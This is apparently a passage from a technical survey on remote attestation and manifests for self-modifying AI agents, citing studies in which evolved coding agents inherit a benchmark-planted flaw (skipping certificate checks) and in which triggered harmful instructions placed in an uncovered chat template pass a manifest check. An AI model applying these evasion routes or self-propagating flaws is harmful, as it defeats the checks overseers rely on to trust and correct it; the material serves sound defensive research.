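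DGM's designers kept some parts of the loop fixed, including the selection rule and the step that turns test logs into a proposal. A fixed proposal step works as long as the benchmark tests the skills needed for self-modification. Getting better at poetry, for example, does not make an agent better at editing its own code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the proposal step editable by combining two agents in one program, a task agent that solves the problems and a meta agent that edits both the task agent and itself. The researchers report gains on Polyglot comparable to DGM's, and improvements in reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. When they moved evolved hyperagents to a new field, grading Olympiad mathematics, nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. The selection rule, the tests and the model stayed fixed in the main experiments, and the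 researchers do not claim to have shown unlimited or accelerating improvement.

Some hyperagents gave themselves a persistent memory and a way to track their own performance. A manifest, which lists an agent's components with a hash for each, would not include that memory if it had been written before the run. All its hashes could still match while a new component shaped the agent's behaviour, so the verifier also has to check for components the manifest doesn't list.

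### Flaws that agents passed on

In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler (a program that turns source code into a runnable program) that secretly inserted a backdoor into a program it compiled. It also inserted the code that did this into new versions of itself, so recompiling from clean source code did not remove it. Roesner and Kohno asked whether a self-modifying coding agent could carry a flaw forward in a similar way, assuming an attacker who supplies a benchmark but cannot touch the agent or the model.

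One study evolved DGM, SICA and Hyperagents on either a flawed benchmark or a clean counterpart, each with five tasks. The flaw it examined most was code that connects to a website without checking its certificate, which lets someone on the network impersonate the site. Each evolved agent then attempted ten ordinary tasks that did not call for this shortcut, three times each, and the study counted the insecure solutions.

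The table gives results for the combinations in which they also tested whether the flaw persisted. To do this, they took one contaminated agent from each system and let it evolve further on other benchmarks.

| Agent and model | Insecure after the flawed benchmark | After further evolution on the clean benchmark | After further evolution on a benchmark that penalised the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM with a changed diagnosis prompt, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30, in both runs | 28 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
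| SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30, in both runs | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30, in both runs | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Agents that had evolved only on the clean benchmark wrote no insecure solutions, so the flawed benchmark was the cause. The flaw also appeared in tasks where the connection was a minor detail, such as installing a software package. Even when a task mentioned HTTPS, the secure web protocol, only as part of an address, the contaminated agents produced 10 to 15 insecure solutions out of 15, while the original agents produced none.

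In preliminary runs with DGM's published diagnosis prompt, which requests general improvements to the agent's coding ability, the agent never proposed the kind of code-writing tool that could carry the flaw. Roesner and Kohno changed the prompt to encourage such tools, which their assumed attacker could not have done. The results in the DGM row therefore come from a variant of the system. They suggest that one paragraph of instructions in the diagnosis step can determine whether a flaw spreads.

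Even with the changed prompt, only one of three models passed the flaw on to ordinary tasks. gpt-oss-120b wrote an insecure tool in one of two runs but never called it, so its solutions stayed secure even though the change to its files looked dangerous. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote tools that were secure by default and produced no insecure solutions. In SICA and Hyperagents, however, the same model wrote instructions for skipping the certificate check and applied them in all 30 solutions of every run. The security of its solutions thus depended on the scaffold and the text it had written for itself.

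The type of flaw also mattered. The researchers dropped three of their first five candidates after early trials, and a fourth, a backdoor, mostly failed. A later benchmark, which led agents to skip the signature check on digitally signed data, had mixed results. DGM with the changed prompt wrote 43 insecure solutions out of 48, Hyperagents 35 and SICA 15. With one or two runs per combination, the study shows that contamination can happen but not how often. Every task in the flawed benchmarks related to the flaw, and Roesner and Kohno leave open whether a few such tasks in a large ordinary benchmark would have the same effect.

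In SICA, a committee of three differently prompted models reviews each proposed edit, and it let the insecure instructions through. In the Qwen runs, the reviewers objected to complexity and a lack of testing but endorsed skipping the check because doing so raised the score. In the Sonnet run, the meta agent flagged the instruction as bad security practice and proposed a narrower one, but the reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the original instruction stayed in place. The flaw would still have passed even if an attestation report had proved that the approved committee reviewed every edit.

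Roesner and Kohno also tried adding a fourth reviewer told to veto insecure proposals. It approved the first one on the grounds that the setting was only a test, and half of the resulting solutions were insecure. It rejected the next proposal, and all solutions after that were secure.

The flaw took a different form in each system. In DGM it was a new tool that supplied insecure code. In Hyperagents it was a passage in the task agent's standing guidelines. In one SICA run it was a few lines of scaffold code that added an instruction to the prompt whenever a task seemed to involve a network connection. Hashing only SICA's prompt files would not have revealed this instruction, nor would inspecting the finished prompt for an unrelated task.

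Further evolution on the clean benchmark did not remove the flaw because the benchmark did not penalise it. Code that skips the certificate check still fetches the right page from a legitimate site and passes the test. Evolution on a general security benchmark was hardly more effective, even though the researchers had added a task on certificate checking. The task's wording did not reliably trigger the flaw, so the agents often passed the task while keeping the insecure tool or instruction. They still wrote insecure code in 27 to 30 of 30 ordinary solutions.

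Only the benchmark designed with knowledge of the flaw helped. The zeros in the table can mean different things. Hyperagents deleted the insecure instruction, but SICA kept it in a narrower form that the ordinary tasks did not trigger. DGM added a secure tool beside the insecure one and continued to use both. Reinstalling the approved weights would have changed nothing, because the weights had been correct all along and the flaw was in text and code the agents had written.

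## Finding what a hash of weights and runtime misses

On day 12 the verifier approved the purchasing assistant although its memory and tools had changed since day 1. The measurements in the report do not depend on either, so the changes could not have affected the verifier's decision.

### The independence argument

Let θ be the weights, ρ (rho) the runtime image, x a request, and s the agent state, which for the assistant means the prompt, memory, documents and tools outside the runtime image. The output y depends on all four:

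y ~ F(θ, ρ, s, x)

The hardware signs two hashes and the nonce n:

R = Sign(H(θ), H(ρ), n)

The state s appears in the first line but not in the second. Two assistants with the same weights and runtime therefore produce the same two measurements, whatever their states. The verifier receives only those measurements, so it must make the same decision about both. If it approves the assistant with an empty memory file, it also approves one with any other memory file.

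A longer hash or a better-protected key would make R harder to forge, but R would still have no term for s. Requesting reports more often would not help either. A bank that requested one every minute would receive 1,440 valid reports a day, all with the same two measurements.

The argument has an exception when the runtime's code restricts which states the agent can be in. If the approved runtime refused to load any prompt without the company's signature, a matching H(ρ) would be evidence that someone at the company had signed the prompt. The purchasing assistant's runtime loads whatever its files contain, so a matching hash doesn't rule out any version of those files.

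Suppose the bank asks for three reports. The table shows the signed values beside the state that the reports leave out. The hashes are invented and cut to four characters.

| Request | Nonce (signed) | Weights (signed) | Runtime (signed) | Memory file | Tools | An order from the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, morning | 83d1 | 5e0c | b792 | Empty | 6 | The assistant asks for a second approval |
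| Day 9, evening | 1f6a | 5e0c | b792 | 135 notes | 6 | It may skip the approval if the scaffold retrieves the note |
| Day 12, evening | c047 | 5e0c | b792 | 180 notes | 7 | It can also run the whole order in one call |

Only the nonce differs between the signed values, and the bank chose the nonce.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports an experiment that shows the risk of leaving out one part of s. An attacker replaced an agent's system prompt, and without any defence the attack failed only 27% of the time, when the model refused to follow the new instructions. Comparing a hash of the prompt with the approved hash stopped the attack every time, as expected, since any changed prompt fails the comparison. The 27% is more informative because it shows how little protection the model's own judgement gave. However, the experiment assumes a fixed approved prompt, which an agent that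 rewrites its own instructions does not have.

The same weights can also come with different configurations when no attacker or self-modifying agent is involved. *CounterSteer* (2026), a study of defences against instructions hidden in data, used a Gemma model that existed in two revisions with byte-identical weights. The revisions differed in the chat template, which formats a conversation before the model receives it, and in the settings of the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. All of the study's reported runs used one revision, so the discrepancy does not affect its results. But anyone reproducing them with the other revision would give the model materially different input, even though the weight hash would match.

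### Four causes of the gap

Four separate causes keep the state out of the report, and fixing one leaves the others in place.

The report measures code, but the assistant changed its data. (Weights are also data, but designers already hash them like code.) This division is reasonable for an ordinary web service, where a new price in a database changes the total on an invoice but cannot make the program skip an approval unless a programmer wrote code for that case. Forough and colleagues argue that agents lack this separation because the language model chooses its tools and delegates work according to the text in its input. An agent's permissions are often text too. The assistant's approval policy is a sentence in the prompt file and the day-9 note is a sentence in the memory file, so the model has to weigh one against the other.

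The measurements also date from launch. *Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) criticised attestation as a one-time operation that conveys nothing about a program's runtime state or input. If the company had added the memory file to the launch measurement on day 1, the report would still contain the hash of an empty file on day 12. Repeating the measurement solves this problem only for the files it covers, so hashing the weights every hour would still miss the note.

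Another cause is that a measured interpreter can run unmeasured input. The assistant's runtime image includes the Python interpreter, which runs Python scripts. When the interpreter runs the day-12 script, the processor executes only instructions from the approved image, but the orders follow a procedure that no one reviewed.

The model is an interpreter in a looser sense, since the same weights turn new text into new actions. A reviewer can usually work out what a script does by reading it, but the effect of a sentence is harder to predict because it depends on the model and everything else in the model's input.

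Finally, some of the assistant's state may be stored on other machines. If its document index runs on a separate search service, a hash of the assistant's entire disk would not change when a supplier replaced a price list there. The company could run the search service in its own TEE and ask for a second report, but that report would identify only the search software, not the price list it holds as data. Forough and colleagues similarly note that attestation can authenticate a tool's server, but the tool may still return harmful instructions.

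### Hashing the whole disk image

A deployment can measure more than the weights and runtime by hashing a full disk image that contains the operating system, the runtime, the prompt file and the original tools. The measurement would then include the approval policy too.

This is an improvement for day 1, because if someone deleted the approval policy before launch, the image would have a different hash and the verifier would reject it. But the hash covers only the initial text. The image has to stay read-only for its hash to remain valid, so an agent that keeps notes needs a separate writable volume for them. The assistant's memory file and its new script are on that volume, so the image hash is the same on day 12 as on day 1.

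The writable volume can even override the image. Container systems commonly place a writable layer over a read-only one. When a program edits a file from the image, the system copies the file to the upper layer and uses that copy from then on. If the company let the assistant edit its own prompt, the hash would still cover the approved prompt in the image, but the scaffold would load the edited copy.

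A restart does not reveal the change either, because the machine measures the same image, gets the same value, and only then attaches the volume with all 180 notes.

The company could include the volume in the hash, but then every new note would produce a value new to the verifier. Alternatively, it could give the assistant no writable volume. The image hash would then cover everything that survives a restart on that machine, but the assistant would lose its notes on every supplier overnight. Documents on the search service would still be outside the hash.

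### Measuring files and checking programs as they run

Engineers have worked on the limits of launch measurements for more than twenty years. Linux includes the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which hashes files selected by a policy when programs open or execute them. IMA adds each hash to a log and extends a protected register with it, much as TDX guest software does with its runtime registers.

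IMA can measure a file long after launch, so it helps with the timing problem. Whether it records the day-12 script depends on the policy and on how the scaffold starts the script. If the scaffold executes the file directly, a rule for executed files covers it. If the scaffold starts Python and passes it the script's name, Linux counts Python as the executed program, and only a rule for files that programs read will cover the script. A broad enough policy could also measure the memory file each time the scaffold opens it, but that hash would change daily, as would a hash of the whole volume. IMA would not record a document that arrives over the network and is never saved as a local file.

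Haldar and colleagues wanted to avoid approved hashes for programs that change often. They pointed out that users apply software patches in any combination, so the number of possible versions grows exponentially, with ten independent patches giving 1,024 combinations. Their alternative, semantic remote attestation, uses an ordinary hash for the software up to and including a virtual machine that runs portable code, such as the Java virtual machine. The virtual machine then checks properties of the code it runs and attests the results.

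For example, a remote party can require a program to use only a restricted interface for input and output, which prevents it from opening arbitrary network connections. The remote party can also send its own analysis code for the virtual machine to run. Because the virtual machine controls every step of the program, it can also check the program's inputs and current state. Haldar and colleagues built a prototype with two applications, a peer-to-peer protocol and a distributed computation.

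Semantic attestation addresses the interpreter problem directly by requiring the approved interpreter to examine what it runs. The assistant's runtime could refuse any script that contacts the payment service without first calling the approval function. The method works less well for notes. Haldar and colleagues rely on information in portable code, such as value types and the inputs each function accepts. An English sentence carries no such information, and a program that searched for "no second approval" would miss a paraphrase.

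### Attesting the path through a program

Control-flow attestation measures which instructions a program executed and in what order. *C-FLAT* (Abera, Asokan and colleagues, 2016) presents a design for small devices. The verifier first maps the program as a graph of instruction blocks connected by permitted jumps. While the program runs, a protected component extends a running hash with each block's label, much as a runtime register records events.

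Suppose a program stores whether a user has logged in, and an attacker changes that value from false to true. The code stays the same, but the program now takes the branch for privileged users, so the final hash differs. Abera and colleagues tested the method on the controller of a syringe pump, a program of about 13,000 instructions. When they corrupted the stored dose, the program repeated its pumping loop a different number of times, and the loop counts in the report revealed the attack.

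A single hash is useful only if the verifier knows all the valid paths. According to *SpecCFA* (2024), the number of paths can become unmanageable in complex software, so more recent designs send the full log of jumps. *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026) adds that a verifier cannot feasibly recover a long log from its hash.

Researchers have recently extended control-flow attestation to the processors that run AI models. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) traces both the main program and the GPU programs it starts, called kernels. The verifier checks whether the right kernel ran at each point, with the right number of threads and along a permitted path. The tests, on an embedded NVIDIA board, included eight AI inference workloads. WarpGuard can detect an attack that replaces a robot's obstacle detector with another approved model that is wrong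 for the task. A list of approved kernels would miss that attack because both kernels are on the list.

Such a trace would probably not reveal the assistant's note, although this is an inference, not a measurement. If the tokenizer splits the notes "This supplier needs a second approval" and "This supplier needs no second approval" into equally many tokens, the GPU carries out almost the same operations in the same order when the model processes either one. The numbers it multiplies differ, but control-flow attestation does not record them.

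*Privado* (2018), a system that protects neural networks in Intel SGX, offers partial support. It observes that the layers doing most of the computation access memory in the same pattern whatever the input. Some other layers, such as those that replace negative numbers with zero, can access memory differently depending on the values. Memory access is closely related to the instruction path, though not the same.

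Some exceptions are larger. A longer note adds tokens, which changes the amount of work. In models that route each token to a few of many sub-networks, different text can use different parts of the model. But ordinary requests cause the same kinds of variation all day, so the variation is useless as a sign that the memory has changed. Lindenmeier and colleagues exclude data-only attacks inside the GPU, which alter values without altering the execution path.

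The paths do diverge once the model has produced its answer, because the scaffold calls one function to request approval and another to place an order. A control-flow log for day 10 would show an order without a preceding approval request. The scaffold's code permits that path, because an order may already have its approval when a task begins. The verifier would need an additional rule to detect the violation, and it still would not identify the note as the cause. The day-12 script is harder to detect because its execution is one of countless valid paths through the Python interpreter.

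### Recording the data as well

*DIALED* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and Tsudik, 2021) describes an attack that leaves a program's execution path unchanged. A syringe pump's program stores eight settings in a row, followed by the number that selects the pump's output port. An attacker sends a ninth setting, which overwrites the port number with zero. The program then runs its normal steps without starting the pump, so the patient gets no medicine.

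Data-flow attestation is meant to detect such attacks. *OAT* (2018) checks the integrity of critical variables. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues object that OAT relies on programmers to mark those variables correctly, even though programmers' mistakes cause most of these vulnerabilities. DIALED instead logs every data input, defined as any value the program reads from outside its current stack (its working area for local variables). The verifier can then use the code, the execution path and all the inputs to rerun the program on its own machine and check each intermediate value.

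If the same principle were applied to the assistant, the input log would contain the day-9 note, because the scaffold reads the note from a file. The log would therefore capture the change that a hash of the runtime misses. But this would take more resources for an agent than for the devices DIALED targets. Those are chips with 4 to 16 kilobytes of working memory, and *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) observes that their programs typically have few inputs. An agent reads documents and web pages all day, and the verifier would have to run a large language model to repeat its work.

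Even a perfect replay of the assistant's run would find no fault, because the scaffold read a valid note and gave it to the model, and the model produced a valid order. The verifier would have the relevant sentence in its log but would still need some way to decide that the sentence was wrong. In the pump attack, by contrast, the verifier sees a write beyond the end of the settings.

### A model that edits its own weights

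Self-modification does not always leave the weights alone. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave Qwen3.5 models access to their own weights and to their graded answers on practice problems in mathematics. The models could write code to change the weights and run themselves a limited number of times to test an edit. The researchers blocked the usual training methods, so each model had to work out its changes itself. One available tool weakens what a weight matrix W contributes in a chosen direction u by a fraction α:

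W′ = W − α u uᵀ W

The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, made an edit that raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 new problems. The versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters damaged themselves when they edited their weights, and the smallest made no edit.

A hash of the weights would detect the successful edit only after the model submitted it. During an editing session, the model making the changes stays fixed, and the edit affects only the test runs. Submitting the edit replaces the weights in use, so their hash no longer matches the reference value. In five of the first eight sessions that included a final check on reserved problems, the model withdrew its edit, so the hash of the model in use would not have changed.

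The timing problem also applies to weights. If the runtime hashed the model file at launch and later replaced the copy in memory, the report would contain the old hash until something measured the weights again.

The hash also doesn't show how much the behaviour has changed. It would change completely for a 6.6-point gain in mathematics or for an edit with no noticeable effect, but not at all for the Darwin Gödel Machine's evolved scaffold, despite the much larger gain in coding.

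### What a check of the weights establishes

Checking the weights is a good way to detect a substituted model. In the ATI experiments, an attacker who swapped in a different model always succeeded without defences, but never did once the system compared the running model with the approved one. However, Forough and colleagues point out that an approved model with a backdoor from training still passes.

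Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttestLLM*, show how to repeat such a check while a model is in use. They consider a phone or similar device whose maker wants it to run only an authorised model, even if a reseller tries to install another. The device's TEE typically has just 10 to 32 megabytes of secure memory, so the model runs outside it. AttestLLM enlarges the protected area and uses a watermark instead of a hash:

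1. Before sale, the maker adjusts each layer of the model slightly, so that certain stored inputs to the layer produce a secret string of bits.
2. After every 100 tokens that the model generates, by default, the TEE copies a few randomly chosen layers into protected memory.
3. The TEE feeds the stored inputs to those layers and decodes the bits.
4. If any bit is wrong, the system blocks the model.

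Because each round checks only some layers, an attacker who replaces a few may escape detection for a while. With M layers in total, t of them altered and k checked per round, the chance of surviving r rounds is

P = (C(M − t, k) / C(M, k))^r

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a model with 36 layers, of which the attacker has altered four, checking four layers gives the attacker a 61% chance of surviving one round. After ten rounds, or 1,000 tokens, the chance is about 0.7%.

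When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four of the 32 layers in a Llama 3 model, exactly those four failed the check. The checks added 8 to 9% to the time per token on average, whereas running the whole model inside the TEE in segments added more than 470%. Between checks, the system also monitors the memory holding the model for modifications.

AttestLLM solves the launch problem for the weights, but its test doesn't use the user's prompt. The TEE always feeds the layers the same stored inputs, so the bits come out the same whether or not the model's context contains a note about skipping approvals.

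That result can still help the bank investigate the day-10 order. If the weights and runtime are the ones the company tested on day 1, the bank can rule out a substituted model. Unless randomness in the model's word choice caused the missing approval, the cause must be in the employee's request or the agent state.

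## Deciding what else to measure

The bank's attestation report doesn't include measurements of the assistant's prompt, tools, documents or memory. The company can add these measurements. Each one makes one kind of hidden change visible, but someone has to approve a new reference value whenever the component changes for a good reason.

### Building a manifest

The company could build a manifest for the purchasing assistant in five steps:

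1. List everything that can change what the model receives or what the scaffold does with its output.
2. Write each component in a standard form, so that the same content always gives the same bytes.
3. Hash each component.
4. Put the names and hashes in one list and hash the list.
5. Have code in the measured runtime image repeat steps 2 to 4 on the running machine and extend a runtime register with the result.

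For k components, step 4 gives

M = H((name_1, h_1), (name_2, h_2), …, (name_k, h_k))

The machine sends the list with the signed report. The verifier recomputes M, checks that it accounts for the register's value, and compares each entry with its reference value. M's length doesn't depend on the number of entries, so the report's size doesn't limit the size of the manifest.

Step 5 puts the hashing code in the runtime image, so a verifier can tell from a matching H(ρ) which code computed M. Without this step, the manifest is only the company's statement about its machine.

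To find a component that has no entry, such as the day-12 script, the hashing code must go through the whole tool folder instead of looking up six known names.

Here is one possible manifest for the assistant, with invented figures for routine changes.

| Component | What the hash covers | Routine changes in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | Weights | 0 |
| Runtime image | Operating system, Python interpreter, original control code | 1 |
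| Text formatting | Tokenizer and chat template | 0 |
| Prompt file | Standing instructions | 2 |
| Settings | Randomness of word choice, number of notes to retrieve | 1 |
| Embedding model | The model that turns notes and requests into vectors | 0 |
| Tools | Every file in the tool folder | 1 |
| Document index | 12,000 documents | 600 |
| Memory file | The assistant's notes | 450 |

Coverage is the share of behaviour-shaping components that a manifest or report includes. The report the bank has been receiving covers two of the nine rows, or 22%. Adding the next five rows would raise coverage to 78% and require the company to approve only five new values a month. The last two rows account for the other 1,050 changes. One of them contains the day-9 note that caused the day-10 order, so a manifest could reach 78% coverage and still miss that note.

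Most rows take little computing time to measure. In the simulation behind *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, comparing the running model and tool with the approved ones took 0.2 microseconds on average. Large files take longer because they must be read and hashed at every launch. At an assumed reading speed of one gigabyte per second, 100 gigabytes of weights would take 100 seconds.

### What happens when one component is missing

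In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested a manifest on deployments they had altered. Their benchmark, DIB-Bench, hashes six components: the model with its tokenizer, the system prompt, the tools, the retrieval setup, the software dependencies, and the code that edits the model's output. The manifest check passes only if all six hashes match the declared ones.

The first tests changed two things that the manifest did not cover and two that it did. Each test used the model Qwen2.5-7B and 120 synthetic tasks, such as deciding whether a policy allows a request, choosing a tool, or keeping a secret.

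| Change | In the manifest? | Manifest check | Results that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature raised from 0 to 0.7 | No | Passed | 33.3% |
| Instruction added to the chat template | No | Passed | 77.5% |
| System prompt paraphrased | Yes | Failed | 0% |
| Minor update to a software dependency | Yes | Failed | 0% |

The temperature is a number that controls how random the model's choice of words is. It can easily be left off a list of components because it looks like an operating detail. Neither of the two unlisted changes stood out in ordinary testing, as 93.3% and 90.0% of the outputs still passed the standard scoring rules. In repeats with another random seed and other models, the unlisted changes altered between 15.8% and 100% of outputs, and the manifest check passed every time.

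The lower half of the table shows the opposite error. The paraphrase changed the hash, so the check failed even though every decision stayed the same. A manifest detects changes, and Su and colleagues leave a person or a review process to decide whether a change is harmful.

Another pair of tests used an instruction that takes effect only when a certain word appears in a request. The researchers first put it in the system prompt. On ordinary tasks, the altered system made the same decisions as the original, with the same 13.3% rate of harmful outputs. On 58 requests containing the trigger, 81.0% of the outputs were harmful. The manifest check failed, as it should, because the system prompt was one of the six components.

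Then they moved the same logic to the chat template. The ordinary tasks again showed no difference, and this time the manifest check passed. On the triggered requests, 86.2% of the outputs were harmful. An attacker who knows which components the manifest covers can therefore get past it by putting the same text in one it doesn't cover. A self-modifying agent can do this without intending to, since it can store one rule as a note, an instruction or a line of code.

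Su and colleagues propose hashing either the chat template or the resolved prompt, which is the complete text after the scaffold has filled in the template. The hash of the resolved prompt would also change if scaffold code added an instruction, as it did in one run of SICA. For an agent with memory, however, the resolved prompt contains the retrieved notes and the current request, so it differs on nearly every call and only its fixed part can have a reference value.

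The experiment also supports keeping a separate hash for each component. In the main study, which altered one component at a time, the mismatch always appeared only in the altered component. This result follows directly from the design, but it is useful in practice. With a single hash of the whole system, the company's staff would know only that something had changed and would have to search nine components to find out what.

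DIB-Bench tested small models (1.5 to 20 billion parameters), and the researchers chose which components to omit. Its percentages measure how much damage one omission can do, not how often omissions cause damage. Nobody in the tests tried to forge the manifest, which was ordinary software with no hardware signature. The six components do not include memory that the agent itself writes.

### What current proposals cover

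No standard manifest for agents exists yet, but four proposals show what designers currently choose to measure. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) defines a format for signed statements about an agent. It is an early draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that expires in August 2026. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader architecture that MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, developed with two companies and published as a draft for review. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026), short for Know Your Agents, presents an open-source library for governing agents. The fourth, ATI, compares an agent's model, tools and prompt with approved versions before the agent handles a request from another organisation.

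#### Weights

Messous defines a hash of the weights and architecture for a trusted layer beneath the agent, not the agent itself, to report. If an agent uses several models, such as a language model that plans and an image classifier that it calls, the format nests one statement per model, and each statement can carry the signature of that model's owner. If one statement fails, the verifier must reject the whole set unless its policy explicitly allows partial trust.

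Many agents call a model over the internet and never hold its weights. For these agents, the draft falls back on an identifier that the verifier can match with a statement from the model's provider. KYA has a similar limit. Quadri notes that KYA's hash will not reveal a new version of the model that behaves differently under the same prompt.

Spina and colleagues use authenticated encryption to avoid a separate hashing pass over weight files, which can exceed 100 gigabytes. The encryption adds a short tag to the file, and decryption fails if anyone has altered the file, so the machine checks the weights while decrypting them, which it has to do anyway. A key service releases the decryption key only to an approved machine, and the framework recommends recording the resulting digest as evidence.

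#### Instructions

The EAT draft has no field for the system prompt. It mentions prompts and tools only as things attestation could include in the future. Its closest field is a hash of the agent's input policy.

MITRE's framework does cover instructions. It hashes the "guardrail configuration", including system prompts, filter rules and safety policies, when the machine loads those files. Spina and colleagues advise developers to keep these rules in files separate from the source code. If a rule is in the source code, only the hash of the whole container covers it, and a mismatch doesn't show whether someone changed the rule or fixed an unrelated bug.

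KYA and ATI both hash the system prompt. In the ATI experiments, this check stopped every replaced prompt, but it used simple comparisons inside one simulated program, with no signature and no hardware. The checks ran only when a request first arrived, so if the first agent passed the request to a second, nothing checked the second agent's prompt.

A matching prompt hash doesn't protect an agent from hostile instructions in the data it reads. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, such attacks failed 51% of the time with no defences and 52% with all the blocking checks switched on. Spina and colleagues place prompt injection outside the scope of infrastructure attestation. A manifest that includes the purchasing assistant's prompt would expose an edited approval policy, but not an e-mail that persuades the model to ignore the policy.

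#### Tools and generated code

The EAT draft describes tools by what the agent may do, with one field listing its capabilities and another listing the addresses it may contact. Both are plain text, so they can limit what the order-placing script may contact but cannot identify the script. A third field can point to a bill of materials, which lists the software libraries the agent depends on.

Spina and colleagues combine container hashes with the file measurements of Linux's IMA. They acknowledge that these measurements may miss scripts that a program loads dynamically and code that it generates while running. Agents written in Python do both. To compensate, the framework also monitors what programs do, such as which processes they start and which servers they contact, and by default collects this evidence every 60 seconds. That would help detect a script that sends company records to an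 unknown server. But the day-12 script contacts the same payment service as the assistant always has, so its network traffic would probably look normal.

ATI's simulation checked one tool, a web search function, and identified it by its module and function name. Comparing names can catch a replacement from elsewhere, but it would not catch an edit to a function that kept its name. A manifest for an agent that writes its own tools therefore needs a hash of each tool's code.

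#### Documents

MITRE's framework requires a signed list of approved document sources, with database addresses and hashes of document collections. Monitoring inside the protected machine flags any connection to a source that isn't on the list. An address shows only where a document came from. If a supplier uploads a new price list to the company's registered index, the assistant still connects to an approved source, and only the collection's hash would show the change.

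Quadri states that KYA cannot detect changes in the document collection or tools that start returning different data. ATI's check of an agent's configuration does not cover documents.

#### Memory

None of the four proposals hashes the notes an agent writes for itself. KYA's hash covers 18 fields by Quadri's count, though the printed list has 19. They include the prompt, the tools, the access level and the degree of human oversight, but not memory. The library deliberately leaves out anything that changes in routine operation, as memory does, so that the hash stays the same from one run to the next and a change in it can serve as an alarm.

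The EAT draft has one relevant field, a text entry for how long the agent keeps data, with values such as "none", "session" or "24h". A bank could require "none". But whoever issues the statement only declares this value, with no hash of the stored data to support it.

| Component | Messous | Spina and colleagues | Quadri | *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash, or an identifier for a hosted model | Authenticated decryption | Choice of model | Comparison with the approved model |
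| System prompt | Possible future addition | Hash | Hash | Hash |
| Tools | Lists of capabilities and permitted addresses | File hashes; generated code may escape | Part of the hashed definition | One tool, by name |
| Documents | No field | Registered sources | Excluded | Not checked |
| Memory | Retention period, as text | No specific control | Not in the hashed list | Not checked |

KYA also checks behaviour, which could help where its hash does not. It records how much human oversight an agent's configuration calls for and how much the agent actually had in each run. Quadri gives the example of an agent that is configured for shared control but works alone 90% of the time. If the purchasing assistant often skipped approvals, comparing the two records would reveal the pattern even though the approved prompt had not changed, but it might not reveal a single skipped approval on day 10.

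### Who measures and who approves

A complete manifest is worthless if the wrong party can fill it in. ATI's released software relies on reports from the computer that hosts the calling agent. Its developers say it can detect an unauthorised prompt on a trustworthy host but not a false report from a compromised one. KYA also assumes that the operator, who holds the key to its records, is trustworthy. Unlike these two proposals, the EAT draft does not cover the prompt, but it can tie its narrower statement to protected hardware.

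Spina and colleagues collect the measurements inside the protected machine, compare them with the reference values there or in a service next to it, and send out only the signed verdict. This keeps details such as process lists private and avoids sending gigabytes of evidence every minute. The relying party doesn't receive the evidence, so it has to trust the component that makes the comparison.

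The reference values also need protection. The framework separates the platform vendor's values, which cover parts such as the operating-system kernel, from values the customer adds. A customer's administrator cannot override the vendor's values, so a dishonest employee with valid credentials cannot approve a modified kernel. The same rule can limit document sources by letting the customer add them only within bounds the platform sets.

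The purchasing assistant needs a stricter version of this separation. It can write to its tool folder, so it must not be able to write to the list of approved tools. Otherwise it could add the order-placing script to the folder and the script's hash to the list, and the verifier would find a match.

### A service that keeps no memory

A deployed service can avoid much of the problem by not keeping state. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles requests too demanding for the model on a user's device. Apple says it publishes the server software and records the software's measurements in a public log that no one can edit without detection. A user's device sends a request only to servers that can prove they run software recorded in that log.

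Apple also designed the servers to delete a user's data after answering. If the servers work as described, a request cannot leave a note that changes later answers, so the software measurement covers most of what persists between requests. It still does not identify the text the device sends, which can shape the answer as much as any stored note.

For the purchasing assistant, this design would have the same cost as removing its writable volume, because it would lose its notes.

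### Every note or none

Suppose the company puts the memory file in the manifest and has the verifier check it after each note. The assistant writes 15 notes a day, and each one changes the file's hash. In 30 days the verifier reports

15 × 30 = 450 mismatches

This assumes that someone reviews each mismatch and approves the new hash before the next note arrives. At five minutes per note, the reviews take 37.5 hours a month. One of the month's 450 notes is the one about the supplier, a single ordinary sentence on a day with 14 other notes. The verifier would show the same message for it as for a note about delivery times.

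Checking once a day reduces the number of mismatches to 30, but each then covers 15 notes, so reading them takes just as long. Automatically approving each new hash removes the need to read the notes, but it also removes the protection, because the software would approve the file on day 9 just as it would on any other day.

The consequences are more severe if a mismatch cuts off access at once. In MITRE's framework, any mismatch in the software image layer, where the guardrail and document checks also belong, causes trust to be lost immediately. If the memory file were in that layer, the assistant's first note on day 1 would block it from the bank. A mismatch in the runtime layer triggers an alert but leaves access in place. If the memory file were there instead, the company would receive 450 alerts a month and would probably stop reading them.

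If the manifest leaves out the memory file, the verifier reports nothing on day 9, and the bank accepts the order on day 10. The tool folder is different because the company expects it to change about once a month. If the folder is in the manifest, the mismatch from the day-12 script stands out.

The company could try to divide the memory by importance, keeping rules about approvals in the prompt file and harmless facts in the notes. That would make the manifest more useful for rules that people write, but the assistant could still write rules in the notes, as it did with its exemption. The results of Dabas and colleagues also suggest that even a file that holds only facts may need checking.

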